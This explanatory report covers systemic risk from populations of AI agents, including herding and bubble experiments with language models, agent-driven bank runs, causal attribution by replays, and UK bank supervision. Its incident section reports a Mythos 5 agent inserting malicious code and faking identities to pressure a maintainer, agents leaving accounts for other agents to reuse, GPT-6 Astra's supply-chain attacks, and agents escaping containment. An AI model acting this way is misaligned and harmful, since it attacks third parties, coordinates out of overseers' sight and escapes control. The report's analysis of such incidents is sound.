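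Nagaraj and Lee prove that a large multiplier does not create crises by itself. In a very large population with no shared shock, the agents' own losses average almost exactly μ every day, so the total is almost exactly μ/(1 − λ). With a μ of $1 and a λ of 0.6, the average loss is $2.50 every day, including the worst days. Expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, therefore equals the ordinary average. The agents' owners lose more than they would if the agents ignored one another, but they do not face rare, extreme losses.

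A constant λ makes disasters worse only by multiplying an existing shared shock. In the earlier example of a $100 shock, a λ of 0.5 would double the expected shortfall from $21 to $42.

### Reactions that grow under stress

The result changes if λ rises when conditions are bad. Nagaraj and Lee suggest that agents may defer more to their peers when they are short of time or have little evidence of their own. Suppose that μ is $1, and that λ is 0.2 on ordinary days but 0.6 on the 2% of days when the population is under stress. The average loss is then $1.25 on ordinary days and $2.50 on stressful ones, which gives an overall mean of

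0.98 × 1.25 + 0.02 × 2.50 = $1.275.

The worst 5% of days consist of all the stressful days and some ordinary ones, so the expected shortfall at the 95% level is

(2 × 2.50 + 3 × 1.25)/5 = $1.75.

The 47.5-cent difference remains no matter how many agents join the population. It also remains if every agent runs on a different model, which is why Nagaraj and Lee consider the result important.

The agents still share an environment, because stress reaches all of them on the same days. If it reached each agent on different days, the extra losses would average out like any others. The theorem shows that a shared environment can have the same effect as a shared model. Dividing the population into groups that face separate conditions would reduce the excess, but slowly as the number of groups grows. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, which uses slightly different numbers, 16 groups remove about four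 fifths of the excess and 64 groups about nine tenths. But a panic across a whole market would reach every group at once.

The starting level of λ matters as well as its rise under stress, although Nagaraj and Lee advise supervisors to ask about the rise, not the starting level. The multiplier grows faster and faster as λ approaches 1, so in this example a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 adds $1.25 to the average loss, while an equal rise from 0.5 to 0.9 adds $8.

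All of this depends on λ rising, which Nagaraj and Lee call a conjecture. They propose testing it by repeating herding experiments with less time, worse information or a heavier penalty for being wrong alone. Their model is also linear, so it cannot produce tipping points like those De Marzo and colleagues found. It covers only a single period, so it can describe a sharp slump but not the gradual build-up of risk during a boom.

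### Do language models follow the crowd?

In finance, herding means ignoring one's own information to copy other people's trades. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested for it by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

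Eight traders took turns to buy or sell an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each received a private hint that was right 70% of the time, and could see the price and the earlier trades. In one version, the price fully reflected what earlier trades revealed, so a trader always did best by following the hint. In the other, the price adjusted too little after each trade, so copying the crowd was sometimes better.

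| | Full adjustment: models | Full adjustment: professionals | Sluggish price: models | Sluggish price: professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the hint | 61% | 46% | 97% | 51% |
| Traded the same way whatever the hint | 9% | 19% | 0% | 12% |

The models' independence came partly from a mistake. When the price adjusted fully, every trade in which they disregarded their hint went against the crowd. In one round, earlier sales had pushed the price down to about 15.5, and two agents chose to buy even on a bad hint. One reasoned that an asset with a 30% chance of being worth 100 must be worth 30. That would be correct if the hint were the only evidence, but those sales suggested that other traders had received bad hints too. Agents like these would slow a fall in the market whether or not the fall was justified.

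When Hansen and Lee told the models at which moments copying the crowd was optimal, herding in the sluggish market rose from none of the decisions to 47%. The average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, so a trading firm would have good reason to give its agents such guidance. Telling a model only to act as a professional trader who maximises profits made little difference.

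Herding was optimal in 82% of the decisions by these guided agents, compared with 37% for unguided ones. The gap probably arose because, even in this small market, herding made trading more one-sided, which gave the next agent more reason to herd.

In one variation, Hansen and Lee raised the stakes to a million pounds per unit of payoff, and the models traded much as before. This is evidence against the idea that pressure makes agents defer more, but it is weak because a crisis involves more than high stakes.

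They also changed the colours of the hints so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Agents then made errors in a quarter of all decisions, buying on bad news or selling on good. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all of these errors, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved almost as before. If a crisis gave a familiar signal a new meaning, agents that shared a model like the older one could misread it together, which would be common exposure rather than herding.

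### Bubbles in simulated markets

An agent that never copies other traders can still buy a share because its price has been rising. If enough agents do this, they can produce a bubble, in which the price climbs far above what the share's income justifies.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, looked for bubbles in markets where 20 copies of one model traded shares for 30 periods. Each period, a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5%, so a share was worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout. In 19 comparable markets with human traders, the typical gap (root mean squared error) between the average price and 14 was about 21. The gap was less than 1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and about 5 with GPT-3.5, which had the largest gap of the six models.

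Henning and colleagues concluded that the models did not reliably reproduce human bubbles, though they did produce some smaller ones. Markets of Grok-2 agents boomed and crashed, and one of the three markets that mixed all six models had a noticeable bubble.

*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), a later study with almost the same market rules, found much larger errors in some models. The 14 models it tested had typical gaps ranging from almost nothing to more than 10. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the largest gaps, at nearly 11, but the newer Llama 3.3 70B's was only about 0.2.

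Ouyang and Sui also found habits among the agents that could drive a bubble. When a share's latest return was 10 percentage points higher, agents' forecasts of its return over the next ten periods were about 6 points higher. Agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. A price rise therefore made forecasts more optimistic, which led to more buying and a further rise. Instructions that discouraged these habits made bubbles smaller, and instructions that encouraged them made bubbles larger.

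In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), the link from forecasts to prices was more direct. Six agents forecast the price of an asset, and the experimenters set the current price at

(average forecast + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193, so optimism largely fulfils itself.

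Saxena and colleagues ran 15 models for 50 periods, with six copies of one model in each market. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the true value of 60, for at least three periods. Four models produced a bubble in every run, and a fifth did so in 40% of runs. Groups of people had produced bubbles in five out of six runs. GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models kept the price at or very near the true value, and the other seven models misjudged the price without producing a bubble.

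Greater ability seems to have encouraged bubbles up to a point and then helped prevent them. Weaker models did not predict large enough price rises to start a bubble. Models of middling ability could spot a trend and extend it, while some of the most capable models worked out the true value. When the researchers switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3-14B, one of the middling models, its bubbles disappeared.

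The most important result for a supervisor came from mixing models. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast a price of exactly 60 in a market of its own copies. When Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it soon abandoned that forecast and began to predict the others' forecasts. It earned 38% more than they did, and the market became more volatile. After the peak, the price halved in an average of 5.9 periods, compared with 8.6 when all six agents were Qwen. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but the price took longer to peak when it was present, 9.2 periods instead of 6.6.

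A test of Gemini among its own copies would have suggested that it stabilises markets. The same model can stabilise one market and destabilise another, and it may earn its owner more in the one it destabilises.

Saxena and colleagues also ran a market with six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs. In 12% of runs, a bubble followed a fairly calm first half, so a supervisor who took the early calm as a sign of safety would have been wrong. Crockett and Borio criticized the usual indicators of banking risk for the same reason.

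### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things.

| | What the agents did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | Traded on private hints, at a price set by a rule | Less herding than among professionals |
| Henning and colleagues | Bought and sold shares in an auction | Prices mostly near the true value |
| Ouyang and Sui | Bought and sold shares in a similar auction | From almost no mispricing to large bubbles, depending on the model |
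| Saxena and colleagues | Made forecasts that determined the price | Bubbles with five of 15 models, and in half the runs of a mixed market |

Hansen and Lee tested whether agents would abandon private information, which the agents in the other three experiments did not have. An agent that ignores other people's trades but expects every price rise to continue would look independent in Hansen and Lee's market, but could still inflate a bubble in Saxena and colleagues' market. Optimistic forecasts also raised the price immediately under Saxena and colleagues' formula, whereas agents in the auctions needed cash to push it up.

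The choice of model matters at least as much as the design. Henning and colleagues and Ouyang and Sui used almost the same market, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from the models. Two versions of Llama gave opposite results, so a supervisor can learn little about the next version of a model from a reassuring test of the current one. News matters too. The models that Ross and colleagues tested tracked a share's true value fairly well until they all received the same false comments.

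These markets are better tests of booms than of crashes, because the worst falls in real markets often involve sellers who have no choice. Ouyang and Sui did not let their agents borrow, and Saxena and colleagues' agents only made forecasts. No lender or capital rule could force them to sell, as happened to the banks in the fire-sale example.

Central banks are building a simulation that includes broadly similar constraints. *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project of the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare language models that manage investment portfolios with managers that follow fixed rules, under controlled conditions. The researchers want to learn how the models interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The fixed-rule managers are a useful comparison because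 automated trading can be procyclical without AI, as it was in the Korean leveraged funds. The project was still under way in June 2026.

### Could agents cause faster bank runs?

A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps the rest in cash. If customers expect others to withdraw, each does better by withdrawing first, and together they can make a bank fail that would have survived if they had all left their money in. A run is therefore interaction harm, at least when the bank was sound beforehand.

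*Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026) is a November speech by a US Federal Reserve governor. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr warned that customers' agents might move deposits automatically when they notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond. 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on the speech, adds that a run could take only minutes.

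The speed of withdrawals can determine whether a bank survives, even if the total is the same. Suppose a bank has $150 million in cash and can raise another $100 million a day by selling assets at a fair price. If customers steadily withdraw $400 million over three days, the bank can pay them all and have $50 million left. If they withdraw it in an hour, the bank runs out of cash before it has paid half. It must then sell assets at whatever price it can get, borrow from the central bank or close.

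Agents could also increase the number of customers who leave a bank. Many people keep money in accounts that pay poor interest because moving it is a nuisance, and banks rely on this inertia for cheap and stable funding. An agent that compares rates every day would remove some of that inertia, so a bank could lose deposits even without a panic.

Runs also give a reason to take Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture about λ seriously. Other customers' withdrawals give an agent no reason to withdraw on an ordinary day, but a strong reason when the bank looks weak. An agent can therefore respond more strongly to its peers under stress, even if it is no more deferential in general, because their behaviour now matters more to its owner.

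There are several reasons to doubt that AI agents will amplify bank runs. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and to the inertia of depositors, who would first have to hand over control of their accounts. Deposit insurance also removes most ordinary customers' reason to flee a weak bank, though they may still move their money for a better rate. Runs can also be fast without AI, as when customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. Hansen and Lee note that a run on an insolvent bank can be useful because it exposes the insolvency, although the hurried sales that follow may hurt other banks.

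According to EconoTimes, Barr said major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation, or without confirmation that the action matched the customer's instructions. His proposed safeguards include checking that the customer consented to the specific action and placing technical limits on what agents can do, 信報財經新聞 reports.

Checking consent protects each customer from a rogue agent, but it would not stop a run in which every customer had authorised the withdrawal. A limit on how fast agents can move money might slow such a run, much as AMRO's proposal to spread out the Korean funds' trades would reduce their combined effect. The limit would also delay customers with good reasons to move their money, and customers who knew of it might withdraw earlier.

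Trading by agents is at an early stage too. Barr warned that traders who rely on a few similar models might all react to news in the same way, but said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. The Hong Kong report mentions that about 87% of respondents in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* named AI as a major risk, but this figure measures concern rather than how often agents have caused trouble.

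### Retries and shrinking safety margins

Procyclicality can occur without a market. The shops' agents responded to a delay by doubling their orders, which made the delay longer. Two more invented examples show other forms procyclicality could take.

Suppose agents send an online service 800 requests a second, and it can handle 1,000. The service stops for ten seconds, so 8,000 requests pile up. If the agents wait without resending them, the service's spare capacity of 200 requests a second will clear the backlog in 40 seconds.

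Now suppose that some agents send each request twice whenever replies are slow, and that the service does the work both times. If 20% of agents do this, the service receives 960 requests a second and has a backlog of 9,600. With spare capacity of 40 requests a second, it needs four minutes to recover. If more than 25% do it, requests exceed the service's capacity of 1,000 a second and it never recovers on its own. This can happen even if the cause of the original failure is gone and each agent is only trying to finish its task.

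This resembles a λ that rises under stress, because the agents send duplicates only when the service is already slow. Software engineers commonly reduce the problem by making each program wait longer after every failed attempt, and by randomizing the wait so that programs do not all retry at the same time. The service's operator can also discard duplicates.

The second example is about good times. When the hundred shops' agents failed independently, deliveries stopped about once in 36,000 years, because the wholesaler's staff could correct nine mistaken orders a day and received one on average. A manager who noticed this might reduce the staff until they could correct only four a day. Deliveries would then stop about once every ten months, although the agents were as reliable as before. Like Borio's bankers in a boom, the manager would save money immediately by cutting the safety margin,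 and the earlier years without trouble would make the decision look sensible.

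## How can an investigator tell which kind of harm occurred?

Suppose 60 of 100 purchasing agents overpay the same supplier one morning. The payment records show which agents overpaid, when and by how much, but not whether they copied a faulty peer, ran on the same flawed model or bid against one another for scarce stock.

### The reflection problem

Economists met this difficulty when they studied schools and neighbourhoods. Teenagers are more likely to drop out if their classmates do, but this may be because they influence one another or because they have the same bad teachers. Researchers had long known that a shared cause can look like influence. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that influence is hard to detect even when a group has no hidden shared cause. He called this the reflection problem, because a group's average behaviour reflects what its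 members do.

An investigator may be unable to tell from sales records whether trading agents influence one another. In one large population, each agent sells 2 shares per unit of bad news and ignores the others. In another, each agent sells 1 share per unit of bad news, plus half the average number its peers sell. By the formula for the social multiplier, the second population's average is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 shares per unit of bad news. Both populations therefore sell an average of 2 shares per agent after one unit of bad news and 4 after two. If individual agents vary around the average in the same way, even a complete record of every agent's sales would look the same in both populations.

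The difference appears only when someone intervenes. If a regulator stopped agents from seeing one another's trades, sales would stay the same in the first population and halve in the second.

Manski proved that a researcher who doesn't know whose behaviour people pay attention to cannot work it out from behaviour alone, or even establish that any influence exists. Knowing which group each person pays attention to may not be enough either. If the characteristics that define the groups are unrelated to those that directly affect behaviour, every group has the same average, leaving nothing to compare. If one set of characteristics completely determines the other, the researcher can't separate their effects.

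Timestamps alone may not show whether one agent influenced another. An agent that sells two seconds after another may have copied it, or may have taken two seconds longer to read the same news. Manski warned that researchers can use the order of events to identify influence only if they have evidence of how long influence takes.

A record of which agents read which others' posts can help an investigator trace how a fault spread. Suppose agent A reads B's posts and B reads C's, but A never sees C's. If a fault that directly affects only C changes what B posts and then what A does, the influence probably passed through B.

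Manski concluded that researchers also need experiments and people's own explanations of their behaviour. An AI agent's nearest equivalent to such an explanation is the reasoning it writes as it works, but this can mislead. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. Experiments are more promising, because investigators can rerun an AI agent, which they cannot do with a person.

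### Replays and swaps

In the purchasing example, an investigator might get these results:

| Replay | Agents that overpay |
|---|---|
| The whole group, as on the original morning | 60 |
| Each agent alone, without its peers' messages | 12 |
| The whole group, after moving those 12 agents to another model | 1 |

If the 12 agents that fail when run alone are the only ones that use a particular model, that model is probably flawed, and this part of the harm is common exposure. The other 48 overpaid only because of something their peers did. They stop overpaying once the 12 are given a different model, so the fault must have spread from those 12, which is contagion. If the 48 had still overpaid, the investigator would have suspected interaction, such as a bidding war.

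In practice, the investigator has to repeat each replay because language models don't always give the same answer to the same input. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the investigator needs about 300 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Deleting peers' messages also deletes any useful information in them, so it is better to replace false statements with true ones and leave the rest. If agents affect one another through prices or queues, the investigator has to simulate the market, and the result depends on how well the simulation predicts the response to each order.

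Swapping models can also mislead an investigator. A replacement from another vendor may share the original's flaw, so the swap would change nothing and hide the common exposure. The replacement may also respond differently to its peers than the original would, as Gemini 3 Flash did when Saxena and colleagues put it among Qwen agents.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises the replay as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated. They found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

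All of this requires good records of each agent's model version, instructions and inputs, and of whom it acted for. If one person owned all 48 agents and had told them to pay more that morning, the cause would be that person's decision.

### A remainder that measures what is missing

Nagaraj and Lee propose that a supervisor check a population's risk before anything goes wrong by estimating it in two ways. The bottom-up estimate adds up the harm each agent could do under stress, minus what its controls could stop or reverse in time. The top-down estimate predicts the total from a few indicators, such as how many agents share a model, how long they work between human checks and how freely they can message one another.

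Let R be the bottom-up estimate and x the indicators. The best top-down prediction is the average of R for each value of x, written E[R | x]. The variance of R then splits into two parts:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | x]) + E[Var(R | x)].

The indicators explain the first part. The second is the remainder, and the two estimates always agree if and only if it is zero.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example, three indicators account for 1.74 of the variance in risk and random noise adds 0.09, so the indicators explain 95% of the total. Adding a hidden channel that affects risk but is unrelated to the indicators raises the unexplained variance from 0.09 to 1.53, and the indicators then explain only 53%. The increase of 1.44 measures the channel's contribution to the variance, even though the supervisor has never observed the channel.

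The remainder does not identify the channel, and it can understate the channel's importance. If the hidden channel had a correlation of 0.8 with one of the indicators, the indicators would absorb 64% of its effect, and it would add only 0.52 to the remainder. This is realistic because agents that share tools often message one another too.

Agreement between the indicators and the bottom-up estimate is less reassuring than Nagaraj and Lee suggest. They write that agreement certifies that the indicators capture the population's risk, but the theorem assumes that the bottom-up estimate is correct. If the supervisor's inventory leaves out contagion, the two estimates could match perfectly and both miss it.

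To look for interaction, Nagaraj and Lee suggest comparing many populations and including the average number of peers each agent can message among the indicators. If this improves predictions for populations that the supervisor did not use to fit the model, interaction probably matters. If it does not, the supervisor can conclude little, partly because population-wide failures are so rare that the supervisor may have seen one or none.

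### An AI agent attacks a software project

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters for a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

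This was mainly a single-system failure. The agent pursued a task given to it alone, and Mythos 5 frequently attacked again in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated replays. The original test also works as a rough model swap. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that agents took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5. They did so in one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in none of the 44 runs with five other models.

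However, those runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the nine runs may therefore involve contagion. Replaying them without the leftover accounts and messages would show how many.

A number of runs also had a common exposure, a mistake in the task prompt that led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI notes that this cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed.

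Järviniemi and colleagues also found a similar tendency in other providers' models, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A single-system failure in one test could therefore become a common exposure if many firms gave such agents similar tasks.

Several organizations had similar incidents that summer. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that people had lumped them together despite their different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. In Martin's view, the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common.

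### The CrowdStrike update

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 involved no AI agents, but it is a much clearer case of common exposure. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Each would have crashed even if no other computer had received the update, so cutting the links between them would not have helped. Computers running other operating systems kept working, which amounts to a natural swap test.

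It is unclear how much of the later damage the CrowdStrike update caused. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, while its main rivals recovered sooner. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, which replied that Delta's own systems and decisions had prolonged the disruption. Many firms were exposed to the same crash, but weaknesses at Delta may have lengthened its recovery.

In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) cites the update as an example of a software fix that itself caused disruption. She argues that authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than before, because AI is finding so many vulnerabilities that firms must patch their software quickly.

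### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated and described a chain of reactions among trading programs. An investment firm was using a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast-trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster.

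The way the fall ended also suggests interaction. An automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price then began to recover. The pause resembles a link test, but an imperfect one, because it also gave buyers time to return.

The causes are still disputed. CME, which runs the futures exchange, denied that the large sale caused the fall. US prosecutors later said that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed by placing large orders he did not intend to carry out, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. If those orders mattered much, part of the harm came from a person's manipulation rather than from programs working as intended. One could also call a program that ignores prices defective, though it would probably have done little damage in a calm market.

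### Moltbook and its human users

Moltbook, an online forum intended only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its members soon appeared to have founded a religion and to be plotting against people, and many observers thought this behaviour had emerged from the group. But the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the forum's 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could pose as agents and post themselves.

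Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used timing to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents directed by people. The software that ran many of the agents checked the forum at regular intervals, and a person who prompted an agent made its timing irregular. Li traced six episodes that had drawn wide attention and found none that clearly began with an agent acting on its own. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human direction, and the evidence on the others was mixed or too limited to tell.

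The most famous Moltbook episodes are therefore poor evidence of any of the four kinds of harm. But timing is only an indirect clue, since an agent can post on schedule while following its owner's detailed script. Even agents that wrote similar posts without human direction may have copied one another or drawn on the same training data, which is the reflection problem.

The agents that Wijk and colleagues investigated at OpenAI are a better candidate for contagion, because they exchanged messages and most of those active at the time then joined in the harmful activity. But agents at one company may also share a model and a type of task, so an investigator would have to replay them without the messages to learn how many would have done the same thing alone.

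### Who contributed how much?

When several causes combine, a supervisor may still want to know how much each participant added to the risk. Banking researchers have developed measures for this, including CoVaR, which Nagaraj and Lee cite as a model for their own approach. A system's *value at risk* at the 95% level is the daily loss that it exceeds on only 5% of days. CoVaR is the system's value at risk given that a particular institution is in distress. If the system's value at risk is $25 billion when a certain bank is in distress and $10 billion when the bank is in its normal state, the bank's contribution by this measure is $15 billion.

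CoVaR measures association, not cause. A bank that fails only because the whole economy is in trouble will have a high CoVaR even if its failure hurts nobody else. The same would be true of an agent that tends to fail on days when a shared model goes wrong.

Replays allow a more direct calculation. Suppose agent A forges an invoice, agent B approves it and agent C pays it, at a cost of $90,000. Correcting any one of these faults would have saved the full $90,000, so the three savings add up to $270,000, three times the loss.

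The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It is the average amount a fault adds to the loss when the faults are introduced one at a time, across every possible order. In this case, the last fault introduced adds the entire $90,000. Each agent's fault comes last in two of the six orders, so each agent's share is $30,000.

The method is more useful when the roles are unequal. Suppose B and C can each approve and pay the invoice alone, and whichever acts first pays it.

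| Order in which the faults appear | Agent whose fault completes the loss |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A's share of the loss is four sixths, or $60,000, and B's and C's shares are $15,000 each. If an investigator asked only whether correcting one agent would have prevented the loss, both B and C would escape responsibility, because if either had been corrected, the other would still have paid.

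With three agents, the calculation requires eight replays, one for each combination of faulty and corrected agents. With 20 agents, it requires more than a million, so investigators would have to sample the possible orders.

The shares divide responsibility by convention. They do not measure how much each fault caused or show who behaved badly. If a hundred identical agents each double their orders after a delay, each gets a 1% share of the responsibility for the shortage, even though all of them followed sensible instructions.

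The result also depends on whom the investigator includes in the calculation. Suppose three firms' agents each lose $30,000 because of a flaw in the model they share. If the investigator includes only the agents, each firm's share is $30,000 and the developer's is nothing. If the developer is included, each loss requires both the flaw and a firm's decision to use the model, so the developer and the firm split it equally. The developer's share is then $45,000, and each firm's is $15,000.

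## How did banking divide the work, and how much of its experience carries over?

Knowing how a harm arose does not settle which public body should have prevented it. Since the 2008 financial crisis, many countries have made one body responsible for the financial system as a whole and left individual firms to others. The UK divides these responsibilities unusually explicitly, and its recent history shows what such a division can do and where the boundary is unclear.

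### Who does what in the UK

The main job of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) is to identify, monitor and reduce systemic risks, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026). Its secondary job is to support the government's economic policy. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), also part of the Bank, supervises the soundness of individual banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

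The FPC does not supervise firms itself. It sets one requirement directly, the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that it can release in a downturn. It can also give the PRA and the FCA binding directions on certain matters. In 2021, for example, it directed the PRA on the leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can borrow regardless of how risky its assets are.

Elsewhere it can only make recommendations. In March 2023 it recommended that the Pensions Regulator, which oversees workplace pension schemes, should have a remit to take financial stability into account. The Bank of England still listed this as outstanding in November 2026. A system-wide supervisor that can only recommend may wait years for someone else to close a gap it has identified.

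### A limit on the whole market

Mortgages of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income are riskier than most, and households with heavy debts tend to cut their spending sharply in a recession. In 2014 the FPC recommended that such loans should make up no more than 15% of each large lender's new mortgages. In June 2025 it changed its recommendation to say that the PRA and the FCA should aim to keep these loans to 15% of all new mortgages from lenders that each lend more than £150 million a year, while allowing individual lenders to exceed that share. The two regulators published their final policy in October 2026.

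An invented market with three lenders shows the difference.

| Lender | New mortgages | High loan-to-income mortgages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| B | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| C | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Whole market | 100,000 | 14,000 | 14% |

Under the old rule, lender A would have to cut its risky loans to 7,500, which would lower the risky share of the whole market to 11.5% even though it was already below 15%. Under the new rule, A can carry on. But if B then raises its share of risky loans from 10% to 15%, the market's share reaches 15.5%. B is still lending more cautiously than A, and its books don't show that the market has crossed the limit.

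The recommendation then leaves the PRA and the FCA to decide whether A or B should cut back, so even a rule that applies only to the total depends on people who supervise firms.

### A buffer and its offset

The boundary is harder to see in the rules on bank capital, which the FPC finished reviewing in November 2026. Three of the requirements depend on a bank's UK lending. Their sizes below are percentages of risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier loans more weight.

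| Requirement | Purpose | Who sets it | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countercyclical buffer | To absorb losses in a downturn without a sharp cut in lending | The FPC, at one rate for all UK lending | 2% |
| Buffer for systemically important banks | To reflect the greater damage that their failure would do | The PRA, within a framework from the FPC | 1–2% |
| Geographic concentration | To cover losses at a bank whose loans are concentrated in one region | The PRA, bank by bank | About 0.3% on average |

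Banks told the review that these requirements overlapped. They argued that a bank that scored high on one tended to score high on the others, and that the three together added up to more capital than past losses would justify. Other respondents said that each requirement dealt with a different risk. The FPC and the committee that runs the PRA agreed that each had a distinct role, but found that the combined total tended to be higher for banks focused on the UK. Those banks did not look more vulnerable, since their capital fell by less on average in the 2025 stress test than that of internationally active banks.

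Part of the cause was the FPC's 2019 decision to raise the normal rate of the countercyclical buffer from about 1% to about 2%. An accompanying cut in Pillar 2A, the bank-by-bank requirements that include the one for geographic concentration, offset half of the increase. The PRA will now consult on a further cut to offset the rest.

For a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, all from UK lending, the 2019 decision added £1 billion to its buffer and cut its Pillar 2A requirement by £500 million. The new proposal would cut the Pillar 2A requirement by another £500 million. The bank's total requirement would then return to its level before the 2019 decision, but £1 billion more of it would be in a buffer that the FPC can release in a downturn.

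The change, together with an updated method for measuring geographic concentration, would lower the average Tier 1 capital requirement from 13.6% to 13.0% at systemically important banks focused on the UK, and from 13.1% to 12.8% for the major UK banks as a group. Tier 1 capital absorbs losses while a bank is still running. The FPC's benchmark for the whole system is about 13%, down from about 14% before December 2025. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) notes that banks could use the released capital for dividends and share buybacks as well as lending.

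Even the benchmark combines the two levels. An earlier issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* explains that the benchmark is the 11% that the FPC considers optimal for the economy plus 2 percentage points for weaknesses in how banks measure risk, which Pillar 2A covers bank by bank.

Microprudential and macroprudential supervision overlap partly because the same risk can fall under both. A loan book concentrated in the UK is a weakness of the bank that holds it, and if most UK banks have one, it is also an exposure they share. Similarly, a flaw in a widely used foundation model is both a weakness of each agent built on it and an exposure those agents share, so a supervisor of AI agents should expect similar arguments about double counting.

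### Are there really two jobs?

Tucker (2015), a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Microprudential versus Macroprudential Supervision* that neither kind of supervision is well defined by itself. He compares financial stability to a common pasture. No firm can be excluded from its benefits, but each firm that secretly takes on more risk reduces the system's capacity to withstand a shock. A firm that believes the others are being careful has more reason to cheat.

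Tucker thinks a country must first choose a standard of resilience, meaning how large a shock the system should be able to survive. The standard depends on how shocks arise, how losses spread and how much risk of a crisis society will tolerate. Experts can study the first two, but Tucker thinks elected politicians must approve the third, because nobody knows whether greater safety reduces growth in the long run. Microprudential supervisors then look for firms that are hiding risks, and macroprudential policymakers adjust the requirements when the world becomes more dangerous than the standard allowed for. Without a common standard, supervisors told only to keep banks "safe" cannot know how safe is enough. Tucker attributes the failure of bank supervision before 2008 largely to such muddled objectives.

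The capital review supports this view, since the FPC could judge the separate requirements only by asking what they added up to. Tucker still favours separate committees, with a shared objective and most members sitting on only one of them. Finding hidden risks takes a forensic and sceptical mind, whereas setting the standard takes an economist's, and an organisation with several tasks tends to neglect the less visible ones. The work can therefore still be divided, but the two sides cannot each have their own definition of success.

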